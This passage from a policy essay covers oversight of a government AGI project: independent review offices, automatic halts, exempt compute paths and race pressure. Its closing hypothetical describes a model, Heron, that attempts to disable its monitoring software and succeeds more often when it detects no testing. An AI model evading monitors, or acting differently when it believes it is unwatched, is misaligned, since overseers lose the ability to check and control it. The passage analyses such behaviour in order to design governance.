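That evidence should come from an office that the project does not fund. The A-12's program manager forwarded optimistic cost figures, which an outside office would have had less reason to do. The office would need authority over scaling decisions as well as access to the project. In a statement to Congress for Anthropic, Clark (2025) described government testing of the company's models but said Anthropic kept "full autonomy" over their release. The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 covers audits and board oversight but is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026).

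The office would also have to specify what evidence it wanted. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) found that the Pentagon has relevant controls for AI software but does not consistently write them into the documents that programs prepare and officials review.

Requiring supervisors to be independent leaves fewer experts to choose from. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a pooled fund to pay outside supervisors, who could order a halt. They admit that these supervisors would still depend on developers for access, and that many of the people able to do the job have worked for a developer or will. A state AGI project might hire most of the remaining experts. An outside office with a small staff could still be useful if it ran its own tests instead of reading the project's summaries.

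Finally, work should stop automatically unless the board approves it. Work on Sentinel continued after the program lost its approval. Under the U.S. Code, a Secretary of Defense who terminates a program after a critical breach must also send Congress a report explaining why and describing the alternatives. An AI law could require less paperwork from officials who stop a project than from those who continue one.

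*Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to meet the standard for more dangerous systems. If researchers don't learn how in time, the automatic halt will become an indefinite ban, and a government may abolish the gate rather than accept the ban. Supporters should say openly that the rule could mean a long pause, because it will probably not survive its first serious use if they present it as a routine check.

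### Pushing work onto exempt paths

A strict gate may drive work to places it does not cover. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for AI companies to adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Companies would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. But pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. A limit on loss alone would have treated them the same. It would also have given developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

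Limits on computing power have a similar gap. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the Chinese report, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, were trained with fewer. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended using such limits only to select models for closer examination, which now looks like good advice.

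Loosening the gate may not bring back work that has moved to an easier path, judging by the growth of the Pentagon's middle tier. Closing that path would be better. An AI law could cover every government-funded project above a set amount of total computing power, whatever the training method or secrecy level, and add tests of what the models can do. Officials could still encourage a private company to do the work outside the project, so the law would also have to cover work done on the government's behalf.

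### Giving a rival the lead

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports legal speed limits on AI that improves itself but calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This worry is reasonable, because if a country is five months ahead and its project needs six months to produce a safety case, the gate could erase that lead, and the rival may have no gate.

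Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* replies that the safety rules activists are likely to seek next, such as outside audits, would add a burden of perhaps 1 percent. That answers the objection to audits, but a halt lasting months would be a far larger burden. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes the premise, accusing Anthropic of treating its beliefs about the race as unquestionable. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* argues that NASA reached the Moon under intense competitive pressure by testing in sequence. This is encouraging, but NASA could learn from a failed test and try again, which an AGI project may not be able to do.

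The value of a lead depends on whether the project can control its model. If staff cannot show that they can, winning the race may only mean that the disaster starts in the United States. But if a rival will soon build an equally dangerous model, a pause by one country gains only time. That time is most useful if governments use it to reach an agreement. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

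Buying the F-35 early did not speed up its design, which also gives officials a reason to question claims of urgency. Before shortening a review, an AI board should ask how much time doing so would save and what a rival could do with that time.

### One model under two sets of rules

Suppose a state AGI project is training a model called Heron, and a rival is thought to be five months behind. The safety staff measure what percentage of a model's attempts to switch off its monitoring software succeed. The project set a limit of 10 percent before training its first model, and Heron's predecessor reached 9 percent. The table follows Heron through the four checkpoints that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes.

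| Checkpoint | Weak rules | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | The safety case is late, so the director starts an "exploratory" run. The board approves it after a third of the computing budget has gone. | An outside agency withholds the computing power. The run starts five weeks late, after the board approves the safety case. |
| After pre-training | Heron scores 11 percent. The director changes the limit to 25 percent above the predecessor's score, or 11.25 percent, and Heron passes. | The 10 percent limit stands. The board allows only post-training that is meant to correct the fault, which takes seven weeks. |
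| Before internal use | The project's testers now report 6 percent. Outside testers want more time, but the director cites the rival and signs a waiver with no end date. Staff use Heron to write its successor's code. | The project's testers report 6 percent, but an outside office finds 13 percent when Heron has no sign that anyone is testing it. The board refuses. The President signs a 30-day waiver for one task, repairing a military network under attack. |
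| Before wider access | The director moves the successor into a secret program that the board has no clearance to see, and lets Heron run its training. | The waiver expires and Heron's access ends. The board refuses any further use until the outside office's figure falls below 10 percent. |

Under the weak rules, Heron gets past the first checkpoint, and each later step makes refusal harder. The records would look fairly good, with a board approval, a passing score and a signed waiver. Only someone who knew the original limit and the date the run started would see the problem.

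The strict rules allow only one exception, the President's waiver. It is dangerous because a month on a military network could be long enough for Heron to do serious harm, and the President could renew it. But Congress would know about the waiver, and no one could lawfully use Heron to build its successor during that month.

The strict rules also use up 12 weeks, more than half of the lead, before the board refuses Heron. If the outside office's figure never falls below 10 percent, the rival will catch up, and the government will face great pressure to rewrite the rules.
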